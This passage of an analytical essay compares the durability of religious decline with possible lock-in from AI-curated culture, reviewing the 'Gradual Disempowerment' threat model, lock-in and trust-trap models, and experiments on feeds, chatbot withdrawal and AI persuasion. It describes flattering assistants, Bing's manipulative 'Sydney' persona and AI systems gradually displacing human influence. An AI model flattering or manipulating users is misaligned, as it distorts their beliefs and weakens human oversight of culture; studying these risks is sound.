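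Surveys with random samples did not find a revival. In the British Social Attitudes survey, cited by Pew Research Center, the share of adults aged 18 to 34 who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8 percent in 2018 to 6 percent in 2024. The sociologist David Voas noted that figures from the large denominations had risen since the worst of the pandemic but remained below their pre-pandemic level. Churches could therefore accurately report growth since 2021 while having fewer worshippers than in 2019.

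The Bible Society defended its "Quiet Revival" report for almost a year, then withdrew it on March 26, 2026, after YouGov found serious failures in its systems for detecting fraudulent respondents (The Tablet, *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*). The society's chief executive acknowledged that the sample was no longer a reliable source about religion in Britain (Williams, 2026, *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report*). The society still maintains that Christianity is resurgent in Britain (Religion News Service, 2026, *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*).

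Church Times reports that the society planned to repeat the YouGov survey in 2026 and to commission random-sample surveys from other companies. The random-sample surveys will be more useful. A repeat by YouGov can show what the old panel would have answered without the frauds, but not whether people who join such panels go to church as often as everyone else.

### What sixty years without a rebound can show

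Church attendance in Quebec began its steep fall around 1965, and neither Quebec nor most of Western Europe has had a rebound since. This is not strong evidence that such declines are permanent. If a revival had a 10 percent chance of beginning in any given decade, six decades would pass without one 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53). The chance would have to be about 40 percent per decade for sixty years without a revival to be surprising, with a probability of about 1 in 20.

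Adding countries strengthens the evidence, but less than it would if they were independent. If ten independent countries each had a 10 percent chance of a revival per decade, all ten would go sixty years without one only about once in 550 cases. But Western countries are not independent, since they became rich and built welfare states at about the same time, and the Catholic ones share a pope. If a revival depends on conditions that they all lack, ten countries provide little more evidence than one.

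The evidence is much firmer for the people who stopped going to church in the 1960s and 1970s, because they have had most of a lifetime to return and few have. The same can't be assumed of their grandchildren, who were never churchgoers. Most of them lack the example of practicing parents, but they may also lack their grandparents' grievances. InfoVaticana's *La descristianización de Europa, aliada inesperada de la Iglesia* (2026), on a Catholic news site, describes the journalist Solène Tadié's argument that secularization has removed inherited hostility to the Church along with inherited faith. In a 2025 Ifop survey, 41 percent of French people over 65 said that sexual abuse most influenced their opinion of the Church, compared with 25 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

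In Quebec, resentment of the old Church, one reason people stay away, should also fade as the generation that left it dies. That alone would not give anyone a reason to attend. Young French adults are less preoccupied with the scandals than their elders, yet the great majority still don't attend Mass.

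## Does the argument carry over to culture that AI systems select for each person?

Most young French adults stay away from Mass by choice, and people who let AI systems choose their news, entertainment and advice mostly do so freely too. If religious decline lasts because people choose it, the changes that come with AI-curated culture might also last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such changes could become effectively irreversible. In its scenario, AI systems take over the human work that the economy, the state and culture depend on, and people gradually lose influence over all three without any AI system seizing power. The paper's account of culture doesn't compare chosen with forced secularization, so any parallel with religion is an inference from it.

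### Why culture has needed people

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as cultural variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses or by force. All of them have needed people to carry them, so a variant that badly damaged its community tended to disappear with it. The Shakers, an American Protestant sect that required celibacy, could grow only by recruiting outsiders and have almost died out. Murderous ideologies have still lasted for decades, but this dependence on people kept the worst ones from lasting indefinitely. People have also deliberately steered culture through schools, criticism and rules about what may be published.

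Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to make the books and films, choose among them and talk about them. AI systems can do all of this. An idea could then survive because AI systems reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits its human audience. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles ended up in the training text for later models. Unrelated models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

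People would go along with the change because it offers things they want. Few people have a friend with unlimited patience and affection, but AI systems can supply something similar at any hour. They also make stories, songs and analysis cheaply and to each person's taste. Once much of public conversation runs through AI systems, anyone who avoids them misses part of it. Societies need time to learn the dangers of any new medium, as they did with spam and social media, and AI may change culture faster than societies can learn its dangers.

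In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture might flourish as never before and still have little influence. Similarly, many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and larger audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in modern states. Kulveit and colleagues say this outcome is not obviously bad in itself, but people would be less able to steer how culture developed. In the worse outcome, an ideology that no longer depended on living believers could do more harm than any before it.

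*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that culture loses an old constraint once AI makes human labor obsolete. But it argues that people will still decide what gets made as long as they can pay for it. It also expects that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. A reply posted under the essay, evidently by Kulveit, objects that culture largely determines what consumers want. It cites people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money but run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate and even Elon Musk's views. The essay's author answered that people will own the AI systems that produce the culture.

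Ownership helps only if the owners want something different from what their systems produce. They may not, because they live in the same culture as everyone else. Copying the people who flourish has a similar weakness, because what counts as flourishing is partly cultural. A devout Quebecer in 1950 and a secular one in 1980 would probably have picked different neighbors to copy.

Another commenter brings up the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because so few writers were as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce for every side, people can have equally entertaining writing that agrees with them, and AI-curated culture might entrench the views they already hold.

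### Two models of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a population that learns from an AI system while the AI system learns from the population. Each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random error, and combines the measurements with the AI's answer. That answer is largely a summary of what users have told the AI, but users treat it as independent evidence. As a result, they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then picks up this overconfidence and passes it on to everyone.

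Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's report, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's answer. A weight of 1 means treating the other's report as exactly as reliable as one's own evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population never settles on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which evidence is multiplied each time it travels from users to the AI and back. If it is 0.5, old evidence returns at half strength, then a quarter, and new measurements eventually correct any early mistake. If it is 1.1, old evidence returns 10 percent stronger every time. The measurements from the first ten rounds then end up with about 60 percent of all the weight, however many come later, so the population becomes certain of whatever errors the first users made. With 100 users, the left side exceeds 1 once both weights are slightly above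 0.1. But people may give an AI less weight if they know its answers reflect a large crowd, so the condition doesn't hold automatically in big populations.

Qiu and colleagues say that giving each user a personal AI only shrinks the echo chamber from everyone to one person. In their formula, it also makes lock-in harder to reach. With a single user, the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so the user or the assistant must give the other's report more weight than its own evidence. An assistant that gives its user's report twice the weight of its own evidence would meet the condition if the user gave the assistant's answers a weight of 0.6. Flattering assistants may come close to this, but most advisers would not.

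In one study, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young. After 200 rounds, they had converged on one extreme or the other on every topic. This shows that opinions can converge, but not that they become hard to change, because the simulated people received no new evidence. The study's analysis of real chatbot conversations gave mixed results.

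The mathematical model also assumes that there is a correct answer, that users never talk to one another, and that nobody realizes the AI is repeating what users told it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems develop without learning from people, could move a population's beliefs back toward the truth. Questions of taste or faith have no measurable answer, so the model applies to them at most as an analogy.

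Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every user a personal assistant. The assistant builds up a picture of its user's values from past behavior, and it draws the user toward that picture by being consistent and convincing. In the simplest version of their model,

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in present circumstances. The constant α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user's values, w is how readily the user learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture.

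If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind them. The table uses the default of 0.05 for w. Its last column, which comes from solving the equations, shows how long a user takes to adjust halfway to a sudden change.

| Assistant | Steps behind steady change | Steps to adjust halfway to a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 |
| Weak pull (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 40 | 25 |
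| Strong pull (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 120 | 80 |
| Strong pull, quick updating (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 40 | 27 |

In the model, users judge the assistant by how well it matches them rather than how well it suits the world, so they keep using it even when it holds them back. With the default settings, a user relies on the assistant more than 99 percent of the time even while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch that develops.

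The effect grows if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose institutions respond to people's values as readily as people learn from experience. Without assistants, society would then change at half the rate that outside circumstances push it to. That fraction would fall to a third with the weak pull in the table and to a seventh with the strong pull.

Tomašev and colleagues call these results value lock-in, but their equations produce a delay. Once circumstances stop changing, the user always catches up, because the assistant's picture catches up too. In one simulation, users under a strong pull stayed badly adapted after an extreme shock, but the run lasted only 150 steps. A long delay could still do serious harm, but it isn't irreversible in any of the senses that apply to religious decline.

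Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever a user's values no longer fit the circumstances. Someone would have to decide which values fit, and people disagree about that in matters of religion. The researchers make no ethical claim here and note that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

Their model suggests that personal assistants would have slowed secularization in the Quebec of 1965. An assistant that had learned its user's habits from years of weekly Mass would have kept reminding her of Mass. Both models therefore describe people who get stuck in old views, whereas secularization led people to adopt new views that lasted. Kulveit and colleagues worry about culture changing in new directions, which is closer to secularization, but they offer no mathematical model of it.

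### How well does the comparison with secularization hold?

Communist repression ended at a known time, and people knew whom to blame for it. When AI selects culture for each person, nobody is punished for reading a newspaper edited by humans instead, so there is no law to repeal or regime to bring down. In this respect, the move to AI-selected culture resembles Quebec's religious decline much more than Russia's. But unlike secularization, the leading AI systems are owned by a few companies, which people can come to resent.

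People who enjoy what an AI system picks for them also aren't hiding a wish for something else, so if the system vanished, no suppressed demand would surface the way hidden faith did in Russia. This is less true of people who use AI mainly because their friends and colleagues do. Many of them might privately prefer to stop but be waiting for others to go first, as in Kuran's account of revolutions, so a change that depended on them could reverse quickly.

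Whether the change is voluntary depends on what people agreed to. A Quebecer who stopped going to Mass knew she had stopped, but someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about a failing marriage may not have chosen the values in its advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that these values come from training and company decisions, and that users may absorb them while believing the information is neutral. Communist schools also taught values that parents had not chosen, although children had to attend them. People who later learned what they had absorbed from a chatbot might resent it, which would make the change less stable than one they had knowingly made.

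Religion and a culture that people run themselves could both lose what they need to recover. Religion needs priests, parishes and parents who practice, and a culture that people run needs editors, critics, teachers and friends who argue with one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes a related argument by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are, their abilities weaken, and resisting becomes steadily harder. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that AI may soon have influenced all human behavior, which would leave researchers with nothing to compare the new culture with.

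Still, books and recordings from before AI will survive, and AI systems could help people learn from them. One person can revive a style of painting from old pictures, for example. Practices that depend on other people, such as a neighborhood debating club, are harder to restore because no one can revive them alone.

Speed is an obvious difference. Secularization mostly took generations. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, print also changed public opinion over generations, while AI is influencing people over years or months. Most people who live through a fast change remember what came before, which should make the change easier to reverse but doesn't guarantee that it will be. In Quebec, the adults who stopped going to Mass remembered church well and mostly stayed away.

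AI systems may also move people in different directions, whereas secularization moved them in one. Quebecers left the same church at about the same time, and each departure made the next one easier. If everyone's assistant selects something different, people might have less in common without adopting a shared set of new beliefs. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't consider uniformity inevitable and expect the outcome to depend on how many companies supply the systems, how similar the systems' answers are, and how much they adapt to each user.

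If AI systems spread people across many different cultures, a whole population would be less likely to get stuck in one false belief, and some groups would probably keep older ways alive for others to return to. But a shared culture could also be harder to rebuild, because a newspaper, like a church service, is more valuable when many other people share it. People who each see a different selection may not notice how many others also miss having something in common.

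Finally, people can stop using an AI product, companies can change it, and governments can regulate it. After the Sydney episode, companies began adjusting their chatbots to keep that personality from returning. No company could have reversed secularization with a similar correction. A correction to an AI system would reach hundreds of millions of users at once, so AI-curated culture could change direction much faster than religious practice ever has. But this makes a cultural change easier to undo only if the people who control the systems want to undo it.

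### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology disrupts them. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and describe a public that watches its own decline, whereas real people interpret what is happening, organize and fight back. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers.

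Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and the Chinese government tightly controls both AI and public debate. Even the anticipation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval that redirects its development before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity.

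The history of religion supports him on divergence. A theory that predicted the same path for Czechs and Slovaks, or for Catholics in Quebec and those in the rest of Canada, would have been wrong.

Jedlička's examples of resistance fit the economic part of the scenario better than the cultural part. Luddites could see that machines were taking their wages, but someone whose tastes shift a little every month has no comparable moment at which to object. Jedlička thinks reactance may lead people to rebel against assistants that feel controlling. But an assistant that gives people what they ask for may never provoke it, and he accepts that some users will come to prefer AI companions to human ones. Resistance also often fails. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were mostly short-lived, and Quebec's conservative Catholics lost at the polls.

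Jedlička is also somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose regulation, new democratic procedures and ways to measure human influence. They believe that people can still intervene, but argue that doing so gets harder with time. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long period before unrest interrupts it.

Kulveit addressed part of this objection in an earlier essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. He describes people who reply that the state will redistribute income when they hear that AI could weaken workers. They say culture and democracy will restrain the state if it stops needing its citizens, and they turn back to the state or the market when they hear that culture may drift. Each answer is reasonable alone, he says, but the market, the state and culture all depend on people being useful, so all three could weaken together.

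This applies to the hope that governments will regulate AI-curated culture. Voters have to want the regulation, and that culture influences what they want. Quebec shows how such a loop can work without AI, if Tremblay-Auger is right that secular voters and secular institutions now sustain each other there. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a danger in regulation itself, because a government able to shape AI-curated culture would have great power over how citizens understand the world, and the Soviet Union is an example of what a state can do with much cruder tools.

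*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful, arguing that because the change would be gradual, people would understand it better as it unfolded and could use AI to help them respond. This argument works for harms that people notice and dislike, but less well if the change also affects what they dislike.

### Is it a loss if nobody wants to go back?

If adults freely adopt a new way of life, know what they are doing and don't wish to return, it is hard to say who has been wronged. Few people think Quebec's government should try to refill the churches for the good of people who are content without them. The same reasoning would apply to culture that AI systems select for each person. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to a trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

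*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, offers a more careful version of this view. Deferring to an AI system can be fine, just as deferring to a good doctor can, but it becomes a problem if it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically her own. On this account, consent matters a great deal, but only when the person giving it is well informed and her judgment is still her own.

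People's present contentment cannot be enough to justify a cultural change, because it would also excuse coercion. Most East Germans don't want to return to church, but the state used penalties and schooling to bring that about. Anyone who thinks the state wronged East Germans' parents must judge a change partly by how it happened, even if people are now content with the result. By that standard, Quebec's religious decline looks much better than East Germany's. AI-curated culture falls somewhere between the two if people choose the systems without knowing how they will be changed by them.

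The philosopher Jon Elster gave another reason to distrust contentment in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because people form them by ceasing to want what they can't have. If someone wants less only because her options are limited, getting what she wants doesn't show that she is well off. Elster distinguished this process from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox doesn't notice what he is doing.

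Elster's idea of adaptive preferences fits forced secularization better than chosen secularization. A Soviet citizen with no church nearby might well have decided that church was not worth having, whereas Quebecers in 1970 stopped wanting church even though their churches were open. The first people to adopt AI-curated culture are like those Quebecers, since they still have human writers, friends and advisers. Their grandchildren might find these human alternatives rare. If they then say they never wanted them, their preferences could be adaptive even though nobody forced anyone. We could test this by making the alternatives easy to find again and seeing whether people take them up.

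In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that such tests would come too late. People notice when they lose a job or a vote, he argues, but a cultural loss is hidden from them because culture forms the preferences they would use to recognize it. He concludes that people can't rely on consumer boycotts and elections. He proposes that assemblies of citizens chosen by lot set binding rules for each new class of cultural AI before companies release it. An index would track how much of culture people still make, select and discuss with one another, and how diverse AI-selected culture remains.

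His argument has a serious problem. If a lack of complaints can be a sign of capture, no amount of satisfaction could show that a change was harmless. A bishop in 1980 could have said that Quebecers who felt no need for Mass had been captured, and they could not have proved him wrong. The argument would also count against changes that almost everyone now welcomes, such as the loss of belief in the divine right of kings. Sahoo's index would avoid part of the difficulty by measuring human involvement directly, but a culture could score well on it and still make people miserable.

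Tomašev and colleagues draw on two philosophers to argue against assistants that hold people to their past preferences. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person in ways she cannot judge beforehand, and Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and future values. But Pettigrew's view therefore still gives some weight to past values. If a woman is devout at twenty and indifferent at fifty, her younger self would have regretted the change, and the theory does not specify how much that regret should count.

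Kulveit and colleagues admit the difficulty in a footnote. They write that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They think we can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. This is plausible for some parts of welfare, because people with very different values can agree that loneliness and early death are bad. But a believer and an atheist could look at the same figures for Quebec since 1960, which show longer lives and much lower church attendance, and disagree about whether its people had lost anything important.

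## Do the effects of AI influence last when the system is taken away?

Researchers can test whether an AI system's influence wears off, although whether a cultural change is a loss depends partly on values. They take the system away from people who have been using it, or contact people again some time after a conversation with a chatbot, and measure how much of the effect remains. The longest follow-up lasted up to ten months, which is very short compared with a religious decline.

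### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

The closest test took place on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts and added some from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one.

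Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, from people who kept their original feed.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Put Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Do not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
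| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. The group in that column was about three times larger, so even a reversal a third as big as the original shift would probably have shown up in the combined results. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change in either group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organizations, and people who were new to it began following conservative activists. If they later went back to the chronological feed, they would still see posts from those accounts. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts on their chronological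 feed than people who never switched.

The followed accounts probably don't explain all of the original shift, because the share of people following any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points and the algorithm was still choosing posts for them at the time. They could explain why the shift would last, but the experiment never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who gave it up had already been using it, and they may differ from people who had deliberately avoided it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits made no difference, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. One of them, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost (2026) that they hadn't expected such a one-directional result, so they may have come up with their explanation afterward.

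An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram fits their account. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues describe it, these users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Switching the algorithm off can't show whether it never influenced these users' politics or did so years earlier and left them following accounts that kept the influence going.

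People's politics did change somewhat when they left Facebook altogether. Deactivating accounts in 2018 reduced political polarization. In 2020 it lowered reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, although that result missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. Someone who leaves a platform loses the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. If this is why leaving had more effect, the opinions people formed on X may have lasted only because their cause was still operating, as public schools and hospitals still operate in Quebec. But users had chosen those accounts themselves, so people who willingly accept an influence may also help keep it going.

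### Taking a chatbot away

Chatbots can influence what people see and also do their work for them, so people may lose the ability to do it alone. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 university students, who did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a pen, every day for a week. Half used ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6. Nobody used it on days 1 and 7, or in a follow-up on day 30.

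Students with access to ChatGPT produced more original and more useful ideas than the others while they had it. By day 7 this advantage had disappeared, but their ideas were still more similar to one another than the other students' ideas were. The table shows the average similarity of ideas on the pen type of task, where 1 means identical.

| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
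| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Nearly half of the extra similarity remained on day 30, but the gap was wider than on day 7, which is odd for an effect that should fade. With about 30 students in each group, a few who happened to think alike could have produced much of the gap. The text also contradicts one of the tables on whether the former ChatGPT users were more original than the others on day 30.

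In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested far more people but waited only a minute after removing the AI. In one experiment, 460 people listed unusual uses for three objects, played a short computer game, and then listed uses for a final object without help. In that final round, people who had seen lists of AI-generated ideas were about as original as people who had received no help. Those who had received general strategies for thinking of ideas were less original, and their ideas were more alike.

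In a second experiment, 640 people did puzzles in which they had to find a word that connects three others. Among those who had received AI guidance on how to find the word, the share of puzzles later solved alone was 10.6 percentage points lower than among people who had received no help, with a margin of error of about 8 points. People can keep applying a strategy after the AI is gone, whereas a list of uses for a shoe doesn't help them much in thinking of uses for a bottle. Advice about how to think, even bad advice, may therefore have a longer-lasting effect than finished answers.

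In schoolwork, finished answers seem to do more harm than guidance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse than the control group on a later exam without it. A version that guided students instead of simply answering avoided most of this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

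Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Adults solved fraction problems either with GPT-5 or alone, and then everyone had to do the last three without AI. In the first experiment, the former AI users solved 57 percent and the others 74 percent, but the researchers had excluded more of the weak performers from the group without AI. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap was much smaller, at 71 versus 77 percent.

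The harm in the second experiment was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The two groups had scored about the same on an earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who had mainly asked for answers also skipped more problems, even though nobody lost money for a wrong answer, which suggests that they had become less willing to try as well as less able.

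People who worked alone also got more practice, so the AI users may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost a skill they had. More practice might close that gap. Losing an established skill would be more serious, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an observational study at several medical centers of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterward. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, and the comparison doesn't show whether doctors would recover the skill if the AI were permanently removed.

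These studies mostly measure whether people can still do things the way they did before using AI, not whether they want to. A writer may be able to work without a chatbot but prefer not to, just as Quebec's lapsed Catholics knew how to attend Mass but mostly didn't want to. Withdrawal experiments would be a better parallel to religious decline if researchers also offered people the AI again and recorded how many declined it.

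### Beliefs after a conversation ends

Chatbots can also change what people think, and researchers have measured how long the changes last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that tried to change their view on a political issue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers later contacted 2,782 of the people whom the AI or the humans had tried to persuade.

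Other experiments tried to change attitudes rather than opinions on an issue. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people. Some had conversations with AI meant to make them more aware that their own beliefs might be wrong, and the rest were a control group.

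| Study | Measured again after | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | A faint trace of the added warmth toward Republicans |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 2 weeks | All of a moderate effect |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36 to 42% of the effect |
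| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 5 to 10 months (median 10) | AI: 1.9 of 12.9 points; humans: 0.4 of 7.3 points |

Most of the political effects faded, whether a person or an AI had produced them, but a small part may last much longer. The British result suggests that 40 percent of an effect survives the first month. If the same share survived each following month, only 0.01 percent would be left after ten months. In the longest study, about 15 percent of the AI's effect was left. The 40 and 15 percent figures come from different experiments, so they only roughly indicate that opinions fall back quickly at first and then more slowly.

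Moral views also shifted for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), some chatbots favored following moral rules and others favored whatever has the best consequences. After two weeks, people's shift toward rules had partly faded, while their shift toward consequences had not measurably changed. The researchers suggest that people had internalized the arguments and weren't merely complying, the distinction Kelman drew. Two weeks is too short to tell, since a political opinion could also look fairly durable at that point and be mostly gone ten months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects beyond two weeks, but some of its comparisons involved only about 20 people.

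Changes to beliefs in conspiracy theories may last longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with AI reduced such beliefs by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on theories about the Kirk assassination, and 872 believers returned for a follow-up. The researchers measured how well people's immediate changes of mind predicted their later beliefs. They caution that this relationship is not a causal effect, because it includes people who changed their minds for reasons other than the AI's arguments.

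Some changes may last longer than others partly because people's surroundings support them afterward. A Democrat who warms to Republicans for five minutes goes back to the same news and friends, while someone who has learned that a rumor is false may rarely hear it again.

All of these experiments tested brief contact, whereas many people use chatbots every day. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person's opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift survives each month. If the conversations continued, the opinion would eventually be about 17 points from where it started after each one. Two months after the last conversation, it would be less than 3 points away. Regular use could therefore have a large influence that mostly fades if people stop. If they like the chatbot and never stop, observers would see a lasting change whether or not the influence is reversible.

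### Patterns in everyday use

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than experiments do, but nobody has taken the AI away from those people. Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

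The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues tested whether new models were responsible by looking for sudden changes in the trend on the three dates when the website switched to a newer version. On their main measure, the trend turned downward all three times. This fits the feedback loop in their model, because each new version is trained on more recent human writing.

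There could be other explanations. For example, a new version may also be better at certain tasks and so attract different questions. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users, diversity fell after version changes on all six of their measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People's requests to a chatbot also may not reflect their beliefs. A student who asks for help with five essays on the same election, for instance, may not have narrower views than before.

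*Who's in Charge?* looks for harm more directly. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these harms.

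Actual harm was harder to detect because the researchers saw only single conversations and had to rely on what users wrote in them. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Many had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and then regretted it. A recurring comment was "it wasn't me". People may notice the harm sooner when a relationship suffers than when they hold a false belief that nobody challenges.

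In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk nevertheless received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share of risky conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

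The ratings are some evidence that people accept this kind of influence willingly. But users rate a conversation before they experience its consequences, so a positive rating doesn't show that they would approve of its effects a year later. Some of the people who regretted sending Claude's messages may well have liked them at first.

### Effects that nobody has measured

None of these studies followed people for years. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that AI research still lacks long-term studies of whole populations, and that hardly anyone has systematically studied how repeated reliance on AI affects people's capacity to decide for themselves. Short studies could miss slow effects, just as polls taken in Quebec in 1965, five years into the Quiet Revolution, would have missed nearly all of the decline in churchgoing.

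The evidence also leaves out children who grow up with AI systems. The adults in these experiments had learned to write, argue and form opinions before chatbots existed, so they had earlier habits to return to. A child who has always asked an AI would have to learn those habits for the first time, much as a lapsed churchgoer's grandson would have to learn religious practice. If AI-curated culture becomes hard to reverse mainly through cohort replacement, experiments on today's adults will overstate how reversible it is.

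The experiments also changed individuals' AI use while the people around them carried on as before. A student who stops using ChatGPT still reads essays that classmates wrote with its help, and an X user who leaves the algorithmic feed still has friends who use it. If a whole country stopped at once, people might recover faster because they could rebuild shared habits together, but the editors and teachers they needed might be gone.

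No study compared people who chose to use an AI system with people who had to use it, and this is the most important gap for the comparison with religion. Gauthier and colleagues paid all their participants to keep to an assigned feed, so they can't show whether the changes would have lasted longer in willing users.

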